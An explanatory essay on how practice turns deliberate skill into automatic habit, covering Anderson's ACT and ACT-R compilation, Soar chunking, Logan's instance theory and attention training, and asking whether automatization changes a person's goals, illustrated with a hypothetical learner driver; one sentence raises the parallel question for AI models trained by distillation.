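# How practice turns deliberate skill into automatic habit, and whether it changes human goals

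## Deliberate and automatic performance, and what counts as a goal

Automatization is the change that practice makes in how a person performs a task. At first the person works slowly, one step at a time, with full attention. After enough repetition, they do the task fast, with attention to spare. Psychologists have several theories of how this change happens, and those theories bear on whether someone who no longer reasons about a task still does it for the same goals.

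Ruth, a hypothetical learner driver, is in an early lesson. As she approaches a junction, she mutters her instructor's list (mirror, signal, brake, clutch, second gear) because the car stalls if she loses her place. She can't hold a conversation at the same time. Two years later, she takes the same junction while telling a passenger about her day. If the passenger asked which pedal she had pressed first, she might have to repeat the foot movements to remember.

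### Facts about driving and the ability to drive

In her first lessons Ruth relies on *declarative knowledge*, facts that she can state, inspect and put to many uses. Knowing that the clutch disconnects the engine from the wheels helps her change gear, explain a stall or pass a written test. Two years later she relies largely on *procedural knowledge*, which she holds as a way of doing something and applies directly, without recalling any facts. Haith and Krakauer point out in *The multiple effects of practice* (2018) that the two terms come from computer science, where a declarative store contains facts from which a system can work out answers and a procedural store contains the answers themselves.

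In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, a technical report that set out an influential theory of skill learning, the psychologist John Anderson (1981) gives a reason for starting with facts even though procedures are much quicker. Anderson argues that a bad fact does limited damage because facts affect behaviour only through general procedures that already serve the person's goals. He imagines telling a gullible child that whatever the child wants has already happened. A child who stores this as a fact will soon run into a contradiction and mark it as a lie. A child who took it in directly as a procedure would treat every wish as already granted and never try to achieve anything. Procedures control behaviour directly, and Anderson thinks a faulty one is much harder to correct. The drawback of starting with facts is that it is slow and puts a heavy load on working memory, the small store that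 holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. On this account, Ruth mutters because she has to keep the instructions in that store while she uses them.

The best-known evidence that one of the two kinds of knowledge can exist without the other comes from H.M., a patient who could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events after a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved over three days even though he never remembered having done the task before. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, object that somebody explained the task to him every day, and that amnesic patients in a later study of unfamiliar tools also needed fresh instructions daily. They conclude that H.M. kept finer control of a movement, not a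 complete skill.

That objection seems right about tennis or driving, since a player who had to be told what a racket is for would hardly be considered skilled. It doesn't settle what happens in purely mental tasks, where the evidence is more direct but narrow. *The Facilitation of Cognitive Procedures is not Dependent on Maintenance of Declarative Memory Elements* reports an experiment in which people practised sorting examples into categories while they could see the category's name. Later, they made more correct comparisons per minute among new examples from those categories than among examples from unpractised ones, even when they could not recall the category's name. The practised judgement therefore got faster without relying on the fact that had first guided it, though judging category membership is a single small step, much simpler than a chain of reasoning.

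Stanley and Krakauer also object to the definition itself. They argue that being able to put something into words is a poor test of knowing a fact, since it is unclear what counts as putting it into words. They describe a punch-drunk boxer who cannot explain how he fights a left-hander but can swing his fists and say that this is how you do it. It is safer to distinguish facts from procedures by how they are used. Ruth consults a fact and then decides what to do about it, whereas she simply carries out a procedure. She still consults facts once she is good at driving, such as that the bridge is closed or that the road is icy this morning.

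### Fitts's three stages

In 1964 the psychologist Paul Fitts divided skill learning into three stages, and most later accounts start from his description. In the *cognitive* stage, the learner understands enough to perform the task roughly, often while rehearsing the instructions in words. In the *associative* stage, the learner finds and corrects errors in that early understanding, and the verbal rehearsal stops. In the *autonomous* stage, performance keeps improving gradually, often indefinitely. Ruth's muttering puts her in the cognitive stage. She is in the associative stage a few months later, when she has stopped muttering but still sometimes catches third gear instead of first. By the time she chats through junctions, she is in the autonomous stage.

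Anderson mapped his own theory onto this sequence. In the cognitive stage, the learner interprets facts. In the associative stage, those facts turn into procedures, and in the autonomous stage the procedures become faster and better matched to the situations where they apply. He also remarked that Fitts's observations, though they seemed true of many skills, had so far defied systematic theoretical analysis. *C-SMB 2.0*, which presents a model of how people learn sequences of key presses, calls the version that Fitts later published with Michael Posner a loose interpretation of everyday observations and of data on aimed movements. The model also adds an earlier mode, in which people only respond to each signal as it appears. The stages are therefore best taken as a description of how performance tends to improve, as seen from outside. They leave open whether the performer's reasons for acting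 stay the same.

### What "automatic" covers

People call Ruth's later driving automatic, but the word bundles together several features. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, a review of the research, separates four of them:

- A process is *uncontrolled* if the person's goals do not govern it. It may start without any goal to start it, or it may carry on in spite of a goal to stop it. (Ruth, as a passenger, presses her foot to the floor when the car in front brakes, and can't help doing so.)
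- It is *unconscious* if the person is unaware of what sets it off, of what it produces, or of the passage from one to the other.
- It is *efficient* if it needs little or no attention.
- It is *fast* if it takes little time.

Moors concludes from many experiments that these features can occur separately. Researchers once commonly assumed that they occur together, so that measuring one would be enough to infer the rest. In some of the experiments, a stop signal flashed too briefly for participants to notice still slowed or halted their responses, which appears to be control without awareness. Critics dispute how well such experiments measure awareness, so some cases are uncertain. Researchers also disagree about which features matter, so Moors advises anyone who calls a process automatic to specify which features they mean.

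For the question of goals, the most important distinction is between low effort and lack of control. Experimenters usually measure effort by adding a second task, such as counting backwards from 100 in sevens, and Ruth's conversation with her passenger is an informal version of the same test. Haith and Krakauer describe a study by Economides and colleagues in which people made a series of choices to reach a reward. At first, a second task made it harder for them to choose according to their goal. With practice they managed both at once, and their choices still followed the goal. This is one study of one kind of decision, but a single clear case is enough to show that we can't infer that someone no longer acts for a reason just because she acts without effort.

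Efficiency also depends on conditions. In *Hierarchical Control and Driving* (Medeiros-Ward, Cooper and Strayer, 2013), driving demanded more attention again when gusts of wind made the task less predictable. Ruth may well stop talking when she crosses a windy bridge. One aspect of what she does can also be automatic while another is not. Her left turn is under her control, since she has decided to visit her sister, but she does not decide how far her hands move the wheel. *On Automaticity and Control*, an essay by a philosopher, proposes that we call a process automatic only in a certain respect, never automatic outright.

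### Goals, and three ways in which they can seem to change

Moors uses *goal* to mean a representation of a desired state, whether or not the person is thinking about it at the time. Goals form hierarchies. Anderson illustrates this with a sum done on paper, which he models with IF-THEN rules called production rules. The top goal is to do the sum. Below it, in descending order, are the goals of working through the columns, adding up the rightmost column, and adding a single digit to the running total. When the model finishes a smaller goal, it drops it and returns to the one above.

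Every goal below the top of such a hierarchy is a *subgoal*, wanted as a step towards something else. A *final goal* is wanted for its own sake. It need not come last in time, and the goal at the top of a particular task may not be final, since a pupil may do the sum only to please a teacher. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine getting the result without the step. Ruth would skip the drive if she could be at her sister's house without it, so reaching the motorway and changing into third gear are both subgoals. If she wants her sister's company for its own sake, that is a final goal.

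An action is *goal-directed* when a person chooses it because they expect it to bring about something they want now. A *habit* is a response that a familiar situation prompts whether or not the person currently wants its result. Haith and Krakauer give the example of a rat that has often pressed a lever for food and keeps pressing when it is not hungry. Experimenters test for habit by making the result worthless and watching whether the action continues, a method called outcome devaluation. Neither definition depends on speed or effort, so a goal-directed action can be quick and a habit can be slow.

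In these terms, the claim that practice has changed a person's goal could mean at least three things. They are easy to confuse because, to an observer, each can look like a person doing something that no longer fits what they set out to do.

With *outdated means*, the goal is the same and still guides the action, but the stored way of reaching it no longer works. For example, Ruth hires a car abroad with the steering wheel on the other side, wants to change gear, and hits the door with her hand.

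With *loss of goal control*, the goal is again the same, but the behaviour no longer depends on it. Ruth sets off for her sister's on a Sunday but takes the turning for her office.

In a *change of final goal*, a person comes to want something different for its own sake. Ruth learned to drive only to get to places, and now she goes for drives with no destination because she loves driving.

Haith and Krakauer give the reach for the door as an everyday example of habit, along with the rat at its lever, and in both an old response outlasts the conditions that suited it. But Ruth reaches for the door only when she wants to change gear, whereas she turns towards the office even though nobody in the car wants to go there. She would call both the reach and the turn mistakes. She would not say that of her aimless drives, though this alone doesn't show that her final goals have changed. Perhaps she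 drives to calm down, and would be just as happy to take a walk if walking worked equally well. In that case driving has only become a subgoal of something she wanted all along.

Subgoals cause another problem, because they can themselves become automatic. Haith and Krakauer imagine the rules of traffic lights changing so that green means stop. A driver who has learned to connect red directly with the goal of stopping would keep stopping at red. The same driver would have no difficulty if someone swapped the brake and the accelerator, because the choice of pedal still depends on the goal of stopping. The subgoal keeps coming up after the reason for it has gone, while the driver's final goals, such as staying alive, are unchanged. An onlooker could easily conclude, wrongly, that the driver now wants to stop at red lights. Anyone asking whether behaviour still depends on a goal therefore has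 to specify which goal, and at what level.

There is fair reason to suspect that practice does more than leave people with outdated means. While Ruth is still working from instructions, she thinks about what she is trying to do each time she acts, so she can notice when a step no longer serves her goal. Practice removes much of that thinking. Her link to the goal may disappear with it or survive in a more compact form, or the activity itself may become something she wants after long repetition. Which of these happens when practice turns deliberate reasoning into habit, and under what conditions? AI researchers ask a version of the same question, because developers train language models on reasoning that another model, or the same model with more computation, has written out (a practice called distillation), and it isn't obvious that a model that learns to skip the reasoning will keep pursuing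 the same things.

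## How facts about a task are compiled into rules for doing it

Anderson's theory of skill learning, ACT (for "adaptive control of thought"), describes how someone like Ruth could get from muttered instructions to driving without them. He published the version in his 1981 report as a journal paper in 1982. ACT is also a computer program, so Anderson had to spell out every step between reading an instruction and acting on it, including steps that a verbal theory could leave vague.

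### Rules, goals and precedence

In ACT, all mental and physical action comes from production rules like those in Anderson's model of the sum. Applying one rule counts as one step of thought. A rule's condition (the IF part) must match information in working memory before its action (the THEN part) can follow.

Most conditions start with a goal. The model works on one goal at a time, so while Ruth's goal is to change gear, her rules for parking can't apply, even if there is an empty space beside her. A few rules have no goal in their conditions, such as one for inferring from footsteps in the aisle that the teacher is coming.

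When several rules fit the same situation, ACT chooses between them by specificity and strength. Anderson illustrates specificity with English plurals. One rule adds -s to any noun, and another produces "men" when the noun is "man". The rule for "man" takes precedence because it covers only a few of the situations that the general rule covers. Strength reflects how often a rule has worked. The model selects stronger rules faster, taking a/s on average, where s is the rule's strength and a is a constant. If the rule for "man" is so weak that the model finishes applying the general rule before selecting the specific one, the result is "mans". Anderson thinks this is why irregular words tend to be common ones, and why young children for a time get an irregular form right only some of the time.

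A beginner has no rules for the new task, only general ones, such as rules for following a list of instructions or copying a worked example. These general rules *interpret* the facts, much as a computer can run a program by reading it line by line. The steps are small because rules that work for any task can't depend on the details of one, and the beginner can easily misunderstand the facts. Anderson observed two students who had just read a textbook's explanation of geometry proofs. It listed the kinds of reason they could give but didn't explain how to find one. Both had some success with the first exercise, but one thought that a rule of geometry justified a line whenever the rule's conclusion matched, and never checked whether its premises held.

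### Merging steps and building in facts

Knowledge compilation has two parts. The first, *composition*, merges rules that the person has used one after the other. Suppose "IF A THEN B" applies and then "IF C THEN D" applies. Composition creates a single new rule:

> IF A and those parts of C not supplied by B, THEN B and D.

Two rules applied in sequence, IF A THEN B and IF C THEN D, combine into the single rule IF A & (C − B) THEN B & D. B is subtracted from C because the second rule's condition often includes something the first rule has just brought about, which no longer needs checking once both actions belong to one step.

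Anderson's simplest example is dialling a telephone number. The beginner has two rules:

- IF the goal is to dial a number, and X is its first digit, THEN dial X.
- IF the goal is to dial a number, and you have just dialled X, and Y comes after X, THEN dial Y.

The action of the first rule is to dial X, which supplies "you have just dialled X" in the second rule's condition, so that clause drops out. The goal appears in both conditions, and the merged rule needs it only once:

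- IF the goal is to dial a number, and X is its first digit, and Y comes after X, THEN dial X and then Y.

This rule works for any number, but the person still has to keep the number in mind while using it. The second part of compilation, *proceduralization*, removes that burden by building the recalled facts into the rule. Mary's number is 432-2815, so X is 4 and Y is 3, and the clauses about the order of the digits no longer have any work to do:

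- IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 4 and then 3.

Further rounds of both processes extend this to the whole number:

- IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815.

The person no longer recalls the number or pauses between digits to work out which comes next. The goal remains as the rule's only condition. Anderson mentions that he can dial certain telephone numbers but doesn't know them as facts. If Mary moves house, someone with this rule will dial her old number while still wanting to talk to her, which is a case of outdated means. Anderson claims more broadly that compilation keeps a skill consistent with the person's goals, but one example about a telephone number isn't enough to establish that.

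He also gives a formula for how quickly the steps disappear. After n rounds of composition, a task that began with N steps has N × aⁿ left, where a is the proportion that remains after each round. If every neighbouring pair merges, a is 1/2, and a task of 16 steps goes to 8, then 4, then 2. If some pairs don't merge, a is larger. With a = 3/4, three rounds leave between six and seven of the 16 steps. The formula counts rounds of composition, which need not match the number of times the person has practised.

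Composition alone soon reaches a limit because merged rules have longer conditions, and everything in a condition has to fit into working memory at once. Proceduralization shortens the conditions by removing clauses. In one of Anderson's geometry examples, composition merges three general rules with a total of 16 conditions and actions into one rule with 11, six of which are conditions. Proceduralization then cuts those six conditions to two.

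Composition could also merge the wrong things. A child doing sums in class might hear the teacher's footsteps partway through, and a mechanism that merged whatever came in sequence would make the footsteps part of the arithmetic rule. Anderson therefore suggests that composition should join two rules only when one sets a goal that the other meets. In this version of the theory, goals help determine which steps are merged.

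People compile a skill slowly, whereas a computer compiles a whole program at once. Anderson thinks this slowness gives some protection against mistakes. A beginner whose instructions include pulling a lever can first consider whether pulling it now would do any harm, but a compiled sequence may have lost that check. If the person is still working partly from the instructions when the check disappears, they have a chance to notice and correct the mistake. Anderson also cites folk wisdom that trainee pilots make most of their errors at intermediate stages of learning, which would fit this account, though he has no figures for it.

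### The geometry student and other evidence

Anderson introduces compilation with a student thinking aloud as he works through geometry exercises. The textbook had just presented the side-angle-side postulate, under which two triangles have the same shape and size if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that required it, the student suspected that the postulate was relevant but couldn't see how, and the transcript marks ten long pauses. He read part of the postulate aloud, found one pair of equal sides and then a side that the triangles shared, and got stuck on two right angles. After reading the postulate aloud again, he finally saw that the right angles were the matching pair.

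After four more problems, two of which used the same postulate, he came to another one. This time he guessed "right off the top of my head", naming a pair of equal angles and saying that the exercise was meant to use side-angle-side.

Anderson points out that the student had become faster, had stopped reciting the postulate, and seemed to recognise it in a single step instead of matching it to the diagram piece by piece. In ACT, composition explains the speed and the single-step recognition, and proceduralization explains why he stopped reciting the postulate.

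This evidence is weak. It comes from one student on two problems with different diagrams, and the second may have been easier. He could have recalled a rule without reciting it aloud. He also talked about what an exercise was "getting to", so he may have been guessing from the chapter he was in. In a later report, *Skill Acquisition* (1985), Anderson conceded that critics could object to such studies for their small samples (often one person) and subjective interpretation.

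That report has better numbers, from 38 people learning the programming language LISP with a computer tutor. They first wrote a short function that returns the first item of a list, then a slightly harder one that returns the second. The median time to type the outline of the definition fell from 237 seconds to 96, and the median number of errors in it fell from two to none. For another part, where they had to name the function's input, the median time fell from 96 seconds to 26 and errors fell from three to none. ACT predicts these large improvements after a single problem. But learners would also improve if they just remembered the first solution and copied it, and according to ACT, beginners do copy worked examples.

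Anderson also draws on a task in which people memorise a few letters and then decide, as fast as they can, whether a new letter is one of them. At first, they take longer when they have memorised more letters, but the difference shrinks as they practise with the same letters. He proposes that they begin with a general rule that requires them to hold the whole set in mind, and gradually acquire specific rules that don't, such as "IF the letter is J, THEN say yes". The general rule remains available, and whichever rule finishes first determines the answer. This change takes hundreds of trials, whereas people can get stuck in a fixed way of solving problems after about half a dozen (the Einstellung effect). Anderson infers that composition works faster than proceduralization. That is hard to reconcile with the example of the geometry student, who had supposedly proceduralized the postulate after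 a handful of exercises.

A sharper test is whether practice in one direction helps in the other. Someone who knows as a fact that one event comes two days after another can work out either date from the other, but a production rule for getting from the first date to the second can't be used in reverse. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, used this difference in three experiments. In the first, 28 students memorised eight examples, such as a sport that took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and again on Monday at 4 p.m. Each example contained a hidden rule (here, two days later and one hour earlier). Over four days, the students then predicted one time from the other, mostly in one direction for each rule.

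Across the experiments, people gradually became better in the direction they had practised than in the reverse direction, as expected if they were acquiring production rules. They also did better on examples they had seen before, which the rules don't explain. Anderson and colleagues conclude that learners use four methods that overlap in time. They start by drawing an analogy with a memorised example, then state the rule to themselves as a fact, and later rely on production rules and remembered answers. The advantage in the practised direction is good evidence that practice produces something more like a rule than a fact, but it doesn't show that the rules form by composition.

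### Why Anderson dropped the mechanism, and its repair

By 1998 Anderson had abandoned knowledge compilation. Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, say he did so because there was too little evidence for it and because it caused what he called "computational misbehavior". The program had too many opportunities to learn faulty rules, some of which sent it into an endless loop or made it stop too early. The merged rules also kept getting larger, so they took more and more computation to match and could do more in one step than any person can. Soar, a rival theory with its own way of merging steps, had the same problem with oversized rules.

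For example, both older mechanisms could learn a single rule that adds any three numbers in one step, but people generally can't do that, however much arithmetic they have done.

The repair belongs to ACT-R, the successor to ACT (the R stands for "rational"). In ACT-R a rule may retrieve at most one item from memory. *Production compilation*, the new mechanism, merges two rules that apply in sequence, and if the first requests a fact that the second then uses, it builds that fact into the merged rule. Composition and proceduralization thus become a single operation. Taatgen and Lee work through an example with three general rules:

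1. IF the goal is to add three numbers, THEN retrieve the sum of the first two.
2. IF the goal is to add three numbers, and you have the sum of the first two, THEN retrieve the sum of that and the third.
3. IF the goal is to add three numbers, and you have the sum of all three, THEN give it as the answer.

Suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 3. Merging rules 1 and 2 directly would give a rule with two retrievals, which ACT-R forbids. Production compilation therefore builds the first retrieved fact, 1 + 2 = 3, into the new rule, leaving only one retrieval: IF the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, THEN retrieve the sum of 3 and that number. Merging this rule with rule 3 builds in the second fact, 3 + 3 = 6, and gives the rule IF the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, THEN the answer is 6.

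This rule is as fast as it could be, but it is useless for any other sum. Each time the new mechanism saves a retrieval, the resulting rule is less general, so the shortcuts are useful only in situations that come up often. Taatgen and Lee expect that people learn 1 + 2 + 3 in this way but not 9 + 3 + 4.

A merged rule can still be fairly general if the rules it came from were very general. Taatgen, in a short overview of the same mechanism, gives the example of a child who wants the past tense of "walk", remembers only "work" and "worked", and copies the pattern. Compiling the general strategy of copying a pattern with that one example produces a much narrower rule, adding -ed, that still applies to any verb.

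### Learning to land planes

Taatgen and Lee tested production compilation on a simplified air-traffic control game. Players use four keys to take planes from a queue, move them between three holding levels and land them. A new plane arrives about every seven seconds, and planes run out of fuel after a few minutes. The weather determines which types of plane can use which runway. Players earn 50 points for each landing and lose 100 for each plane that runs out of fuel.

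The model starts with the instructions stored as facts, along with general rules for actions such as looking at part of the screen or pressing a key. At first it retrieves an instruction (to land a plane, look at the lowest holding level), then retrieves where that level is on the screen, then moves its simulated eyes. After compilation, a single rule does all of this: IF you have to land a plane, THEN look at the bottom left of the screen.

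Taatgen and Lee compared the model with existing data from 65 undergraduates, using the first ten sessions, each ten minutes long. They averaged the results of five runs of the model and left all its adjustable settings at their standard values rather than tuning them to match the students. They measured agreement with r², the square of the correlation, which is 1 when the model's results and the students' rise and fall together exactly.

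| What they compared | r² | Where the model differed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Planes landed per session | 0.97 | It did better in the first few sessions |
| Time to land a plane | 0.98 | Little difference |
| Time to bring in a plane from the queue | 0.91 | It was slower after the first session |
| Time per keystroke while landing a plane | 0.87 | It was slower to find and select a plane, slightly faster to move the cursor |

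The model was also much slower than people at moving planes between levels, except in the first session. Taatgen and Lee attributed this to the one strategy they had given it, checking whether a landing was possible before doing anything else. The model did too well at the start because it already had the location of everything on the screen, which the students had to learn.

The high r² values are less impressive than they look. Most learning curves change quickly at first and then level off, so two of them will correlate well even if different processes produced them, and r² does not show whether the model is slower throughout. The keystroke result has the lowest r² but is more informative, because the model also matched the order of keystroke times, taking longest on the keystrokes that took people longest. Taatgen and Lee show that production compilation is enough to produce roughly human-like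 learning in a fairly complicated task, but they did not test it against another learning mechanism on the same data.

The model also changed its strategy, though no one had programmed the change or given it a new goal or instruction. At first it took one plane from the queue, landed it and went back for the next. Later, like practised players, it kept the lowest holding level full and landed planes whenever a runway was free. It switched because it had become fast enough to bring in planes quicker than it could land them. Someone watching a human player make the same switch might well have concluded that the player now had a different goal.

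Production compilation can still produce bad rules. Suppose a player has once landed a DC-10 on the short runway, and remembers this when another DC-10 turns up. The mechanism can compile that memory into a rule to land DC-10s on the short runway, although the game allows this only in some conditions. Taatgen and Lee blame the strategy of repeating whatever worked before, not compilation. That seems only partly right. Before compilation, the player looked for a past success in a similar situation, so a change in the weather could have affected what came to mind, but the compiled rule skips that search.

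### Phases of learning

Researchers using ACT-R later examined whether people move through Fitts's three distinct stages or just get steadily faster. In *The impact of practice frequency on learning and retention*, Tenison and Anderson (2017) taught 35 people an unfamiliar kind of sum, in which 8$4 means the sum of four numbers counting down from 8, or 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 26. Each person practised 16 problems in one day, some 10 times and others up to 40 times. Tenison and Anderson then used a statistical model to look for sudden drops in the response times for each problem, which would suggest that the person had switched to a different method.

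A model with three phases fitted the data best, however often people had practised the problem. In the first phase, people took longer when there were more numbers to add, so they were presumably calculating. In the second and third phases, how many numbers there were made no difference, as expected if people already knew the answer. Tenison and Anderson describe the second phase as recalling the answer and the third as responding to the problem without recalling anything, which is what a compiled rule like the one for 1 + 2 + 3 would do. By the model's estimates, people took about 8 seconds at the start of the first phase, a little over 3 at the start of the second and about 1.6 at the start of the third.

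Strong evidence shows that people calculate at first and later stop calculating. Recalling an answer and responding directly are harder to distinguish, because neither depends on how many numbers there are to add. Related studies by the same group also used brain imaging, and their ACT-R model predicts both brain responses and response times. However, *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* points out that most of that model's settings came from an earlier model, whose creators had not explained how they fitted it to their data.

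Each problem went through the phases separately. The same person could answer 8$4 at once and still have to work out another problem, just as Ruth may be in Fitts's last stage for changing gear and in his first for reversing with a trailer. The most frequent problems took an average of 14 attempts to reach the second phase, while the least frequent, which came up at longer intervals, took about five. But more of the frequent problems reached the third phase by the end of the day (56% against 36%), because people had seen them four times as often.

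Three days later, people were quicker on problems that had reached a later phase, and the amount of practice made no further difference. They had slowed down on many of the problems they had answered from memory or automatically. Some of these problems had probably slipped back a phase, because people again took longer to add more numbers on problems that had reached only the second phase. If so, the final phase is not permanent, at least after one day's practice, and people who lose the shortcut can still work out the answer.

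Other recent work has extended ACT-R to faster and more physical skills. Anderson and colleagues (2019) added a component that learns settings for actions, and one model with the same parameter values throughout simulated how people learned three video games. In *Cognitive & motor skill transfer across speeds*, one of the learned settings is how long to wait before firing a missile in a game. In *Discovering skill*, Anderson, Betts and colleagues (2021) then extended the theory to people who receive no instructions. They found that discovery can lead to the same skill as instruction, as long as the learner comes to understand what causes what in the task either way. This means that people can also compile facts they discovered themselves.

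In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) applies the idea to metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. He proposes that people begin with explicit strategies, such as deliberately trying to notice when their attention has wandered, and that practice turns these into automatic routines, as it does with driving or arithmetic. He supports this with computer models and existing findings, and describes how an experiment could prove him wrong, but he has not yet run one. If he is right, people can also compile the habit of stopping to ask whether a step still makes sense, which Anderson relied on to catch mistakes during compilation.

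## Chunks, stored examples and trained attention

Psychologists have at least three other accounts of what people gain from practice besides compiled rules. Practice might give people larger familiar patterns or a stock of remembered answers, or it might train their attention to go to certain things automatically. The accounts also differ over whether people store a goal along with what they learn, which affects whether a practised response should stop when the goal changes.

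### Patterns on a chessboard

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but they consider better ones. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this memory test with a master, a good amateur (rated Class A) and a beginner.

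Chase and Simon gave a chess master, a Class A player and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces. Each player then set up as much of it as they could remember. On average, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

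A generally better memory would have helped the master with the random boards too. Chase and Simon propose that he sees a real position as a few *chunks*, each a group of several pieces that he stores and uses as one unit. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but for the master one item can be a castled king and the pawns in front of it.

Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. In a separate task, the players copied a position they could look at as often as they liked, and they seldom took more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance. Chase and Simon used the same two-second limit for the memory task. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other usually had several connections, such as standing on adjacent squares or defending one another. Across longer gaps, the number of connections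 was much closer to chance.

By this measure, the master's first chunk in a middle-game position contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. The master also recalled more chunks per position (7.7, compared with 5.7 and 5.3). This was surprising because, in the theory, everyone has the same short-term memory capacity. He may have grouped his chunks into larger units, or used his knowledge of similar games to infer where some pieces were.

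Three players is a very small sample, and later experiments mostly found that stronger players do somewhat better on random boards too. This is consistent with chunking, because a few familiar patterns will appear on a random board by chance, but the contrast is less clear than it first appeared.

A chess chunk contains pieces and their positions but no goal. The master can use the same chunk to plan an attack, organise a defence or do a task in a psychology experiment. But his goals in past games may have influenced which patterns he learned. Chase and Simon identified 18 strong attacks in the positions they showed him, and in 11 of these attacks he put at least two of the attacking pieces into the same chunk.

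### Rules left behind by solved subgoals

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom extended chunking from what people see to what they do. In their theory, people store patterns together with their responses, starting with small patterns and building up to large ones. In *Learning by Chunking* (1982), they applied a limited version of the theory to a task with 1,023 possible responses, in which any combination of ten lights can come on and the person presses the matching keys.

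A particular pair of lights comes on together in about one trial in four, a particular group of four in about one in 16, and an exact pattern across all ten lights in only one in 1,023. A learner can therefore use a chunk for two lights almost immediately but will rarely use one that covers all ten, so the theory predicts large improvements at first and smaller ones later. The model improved with practice, taking fewer steps to respond.

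Newell later built chunking into Soar, ACT's rival. As Taatgen and Lee describe it, Soar reaches an *impasse* when it has no rule that applies or can't choose between several that do. It then sets itself the subgoal of resolving the impasse. Once it succeeds, it creates a new rule that summarises all the work it did on the subgoal. The next time a similar situation arises, it applies that rule in one step.

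Suppose Ruth is driving to her sister's and comes to a fork where both roads lead there. None of her rules favours either road, so she has to stop and think. She works out that the left road is quicker, because the right one passes a school and the children are about to come out. In Soar's terms, this leaves her with a new rule:

- IF you want to get to your sister's, and you are at the fork, and school is about to finish, THEN go left.

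Next time, she turns left without comparing the roads. She no longer has an impasse to resolve, so she doesn't form the subgoal of choosing between them.

Taatgen and Lee point out that chunking in Soar sometimes produced rules that were too general. If Ruth's rule left out the school, she would take the left road on Sundays as well. She would still be going to her sister's, but by a slower route, which would be outdated means. If the rule left out her sister, she would turn left even when she was going somewhere else, which would be loss of goal control. Soar's rules therefore don't need the subgoal they came from, but they can still depend on a higher goal if it is one of their conditions.

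### A race between calculating and remembering

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) proposed that people can become fast at a task without improving their method. They begin with a general method that is slow but works, which Logan calls an *algorithm*. Each time they use it, they store a separate memory of that occasion, called an *instance*. Eventually they remember the answer before they can work it out. Children learn addition this way. They count at first, and later they just know that 4 + 3 is 7.

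The theory assumes that paying attention to something is enough both to store it and to bring back whatever the person has associated with it before. Remembering and calculating then race each other, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. The stored memories also race each other. No single memory gets any faster, but the more of them there are, the sooner the first one is likely to arrive. Similarly, the lowest roll averages 3.5 with one die, about 2.5 with two, about 1.8 with four and about 1.3 with eight, so each doubling lowers it by less than the one before.

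Logan simulated races with several combinations of speeds for the two processes. On average, the algorithm won 21% of the time after 16 encounters with the same item, and 16% after 32.

His main test on people was *alphabet arithmetic*, in which they judge whether statements such as A + 2 = C are true. Adults usually begin by counting through the alphabet, and each extra letter adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. Logan trained people on 80 problems, which paired each of ten letters with the numbers 2 to 5 in one true and one false statement. They saw every problem 72 times over 12 sessions.

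By the twelfth session, people solved five-step problems almost as fast as two-step ones, so they had presumably stopped counting. When a thirteenth session used letters from the other half of the alphabet, they slowed down considerably. Each extra step again added about 400 milliseconds, which suggests that they had learned the answers to 80 problems but had hardly improved at counting.

Composition, the merging of steps in Anderson's theory, does not easily explain this because, as Logan points out, people did not learn to count in twos and then in fours. But he doesn't think that all skill consists of remembered answers. In another of his experiments, people who judged whether strings of letters were words became slightly faster even at strings they had never seen, which suggests some general improvement. He thinks the theories suit different tasks.

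Logan also tested whether people store each occasion separately. Some participants always judged whether a string of letters was a word, while others alternated between that question and whether they could pronounce it. Among people who began with the word question, those who alternated gained less speed from seeing a string again than those who didn't. Yet they were just as good at estimating how often each string had appeared, as if they had stored every encounter, including the ones that didn't help them respond faster. The difference in speed gains was much less clear among people who began with the pronunciation question. Logan accepts that people might store both separate memories and a single overall strength for each string.

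This is the only one of the three accounts that explicitly makes the goal part of what people store. An instance consists of the goal, what the person saw, how they interpreted it in light of the goal, and how they responded. Seeing the same thing again while pursuing the same goal brings back some of those instances. The person can then act on them if they suit the present task, or work out the answer again. The experiment with the alternating questions fits this account, since remembering that a string is pronounceable doesn't help anyone decide whether it is a word.

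Storing a goal doesn't guarantee that people will act on their current one, though. Logan mentions drivers so deep in conversation with a guest that they arrive at the office instead of the restaurant. Under his theory, the familiar road probably brings back memories of driving to work, and the driver is too distracted to notice that those memories belong to a different trip. Ruth's wrong turn on a Sunday could happen the same way.

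Researchers have since applied the theory to reading, attention and typing. *Motor control for instance* extends it to basic movements such as reaching with a hand or placing a foot.

### What training does to attention

Practice can also change what people notice. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, studied this with a search task. Participants memorised up to four characters (the targets), watched 20 displays in quick succession, and reported whether any target had appeared among the other characters (the distractors).

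Whether characters kept the same role mattered most. Under *consistent mapping*, a target was never a distractor on another trial, as when someone always looked for digits among consonants. Under *varied mapping*, a letter such as J could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. People with varied mapping did worse when they had more characters to memorise or look through, as if they were checking them one by one. With consistent mapping, the number of characters made almost no difference.

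Practice alone is not enough to produce this change. In one experiment, four people completed 24 sessions with varied mapping, each about an hour long, and stopped improving well before the end. When Shiffrin and Schneider then fixed the roles of the characters, the same people were detecting more than 90% of the targets within four sessions. Logan's theory can explain why varied mapping doesn't help: memories of J as a target and memories of J as a distractor prompt opposite responses.

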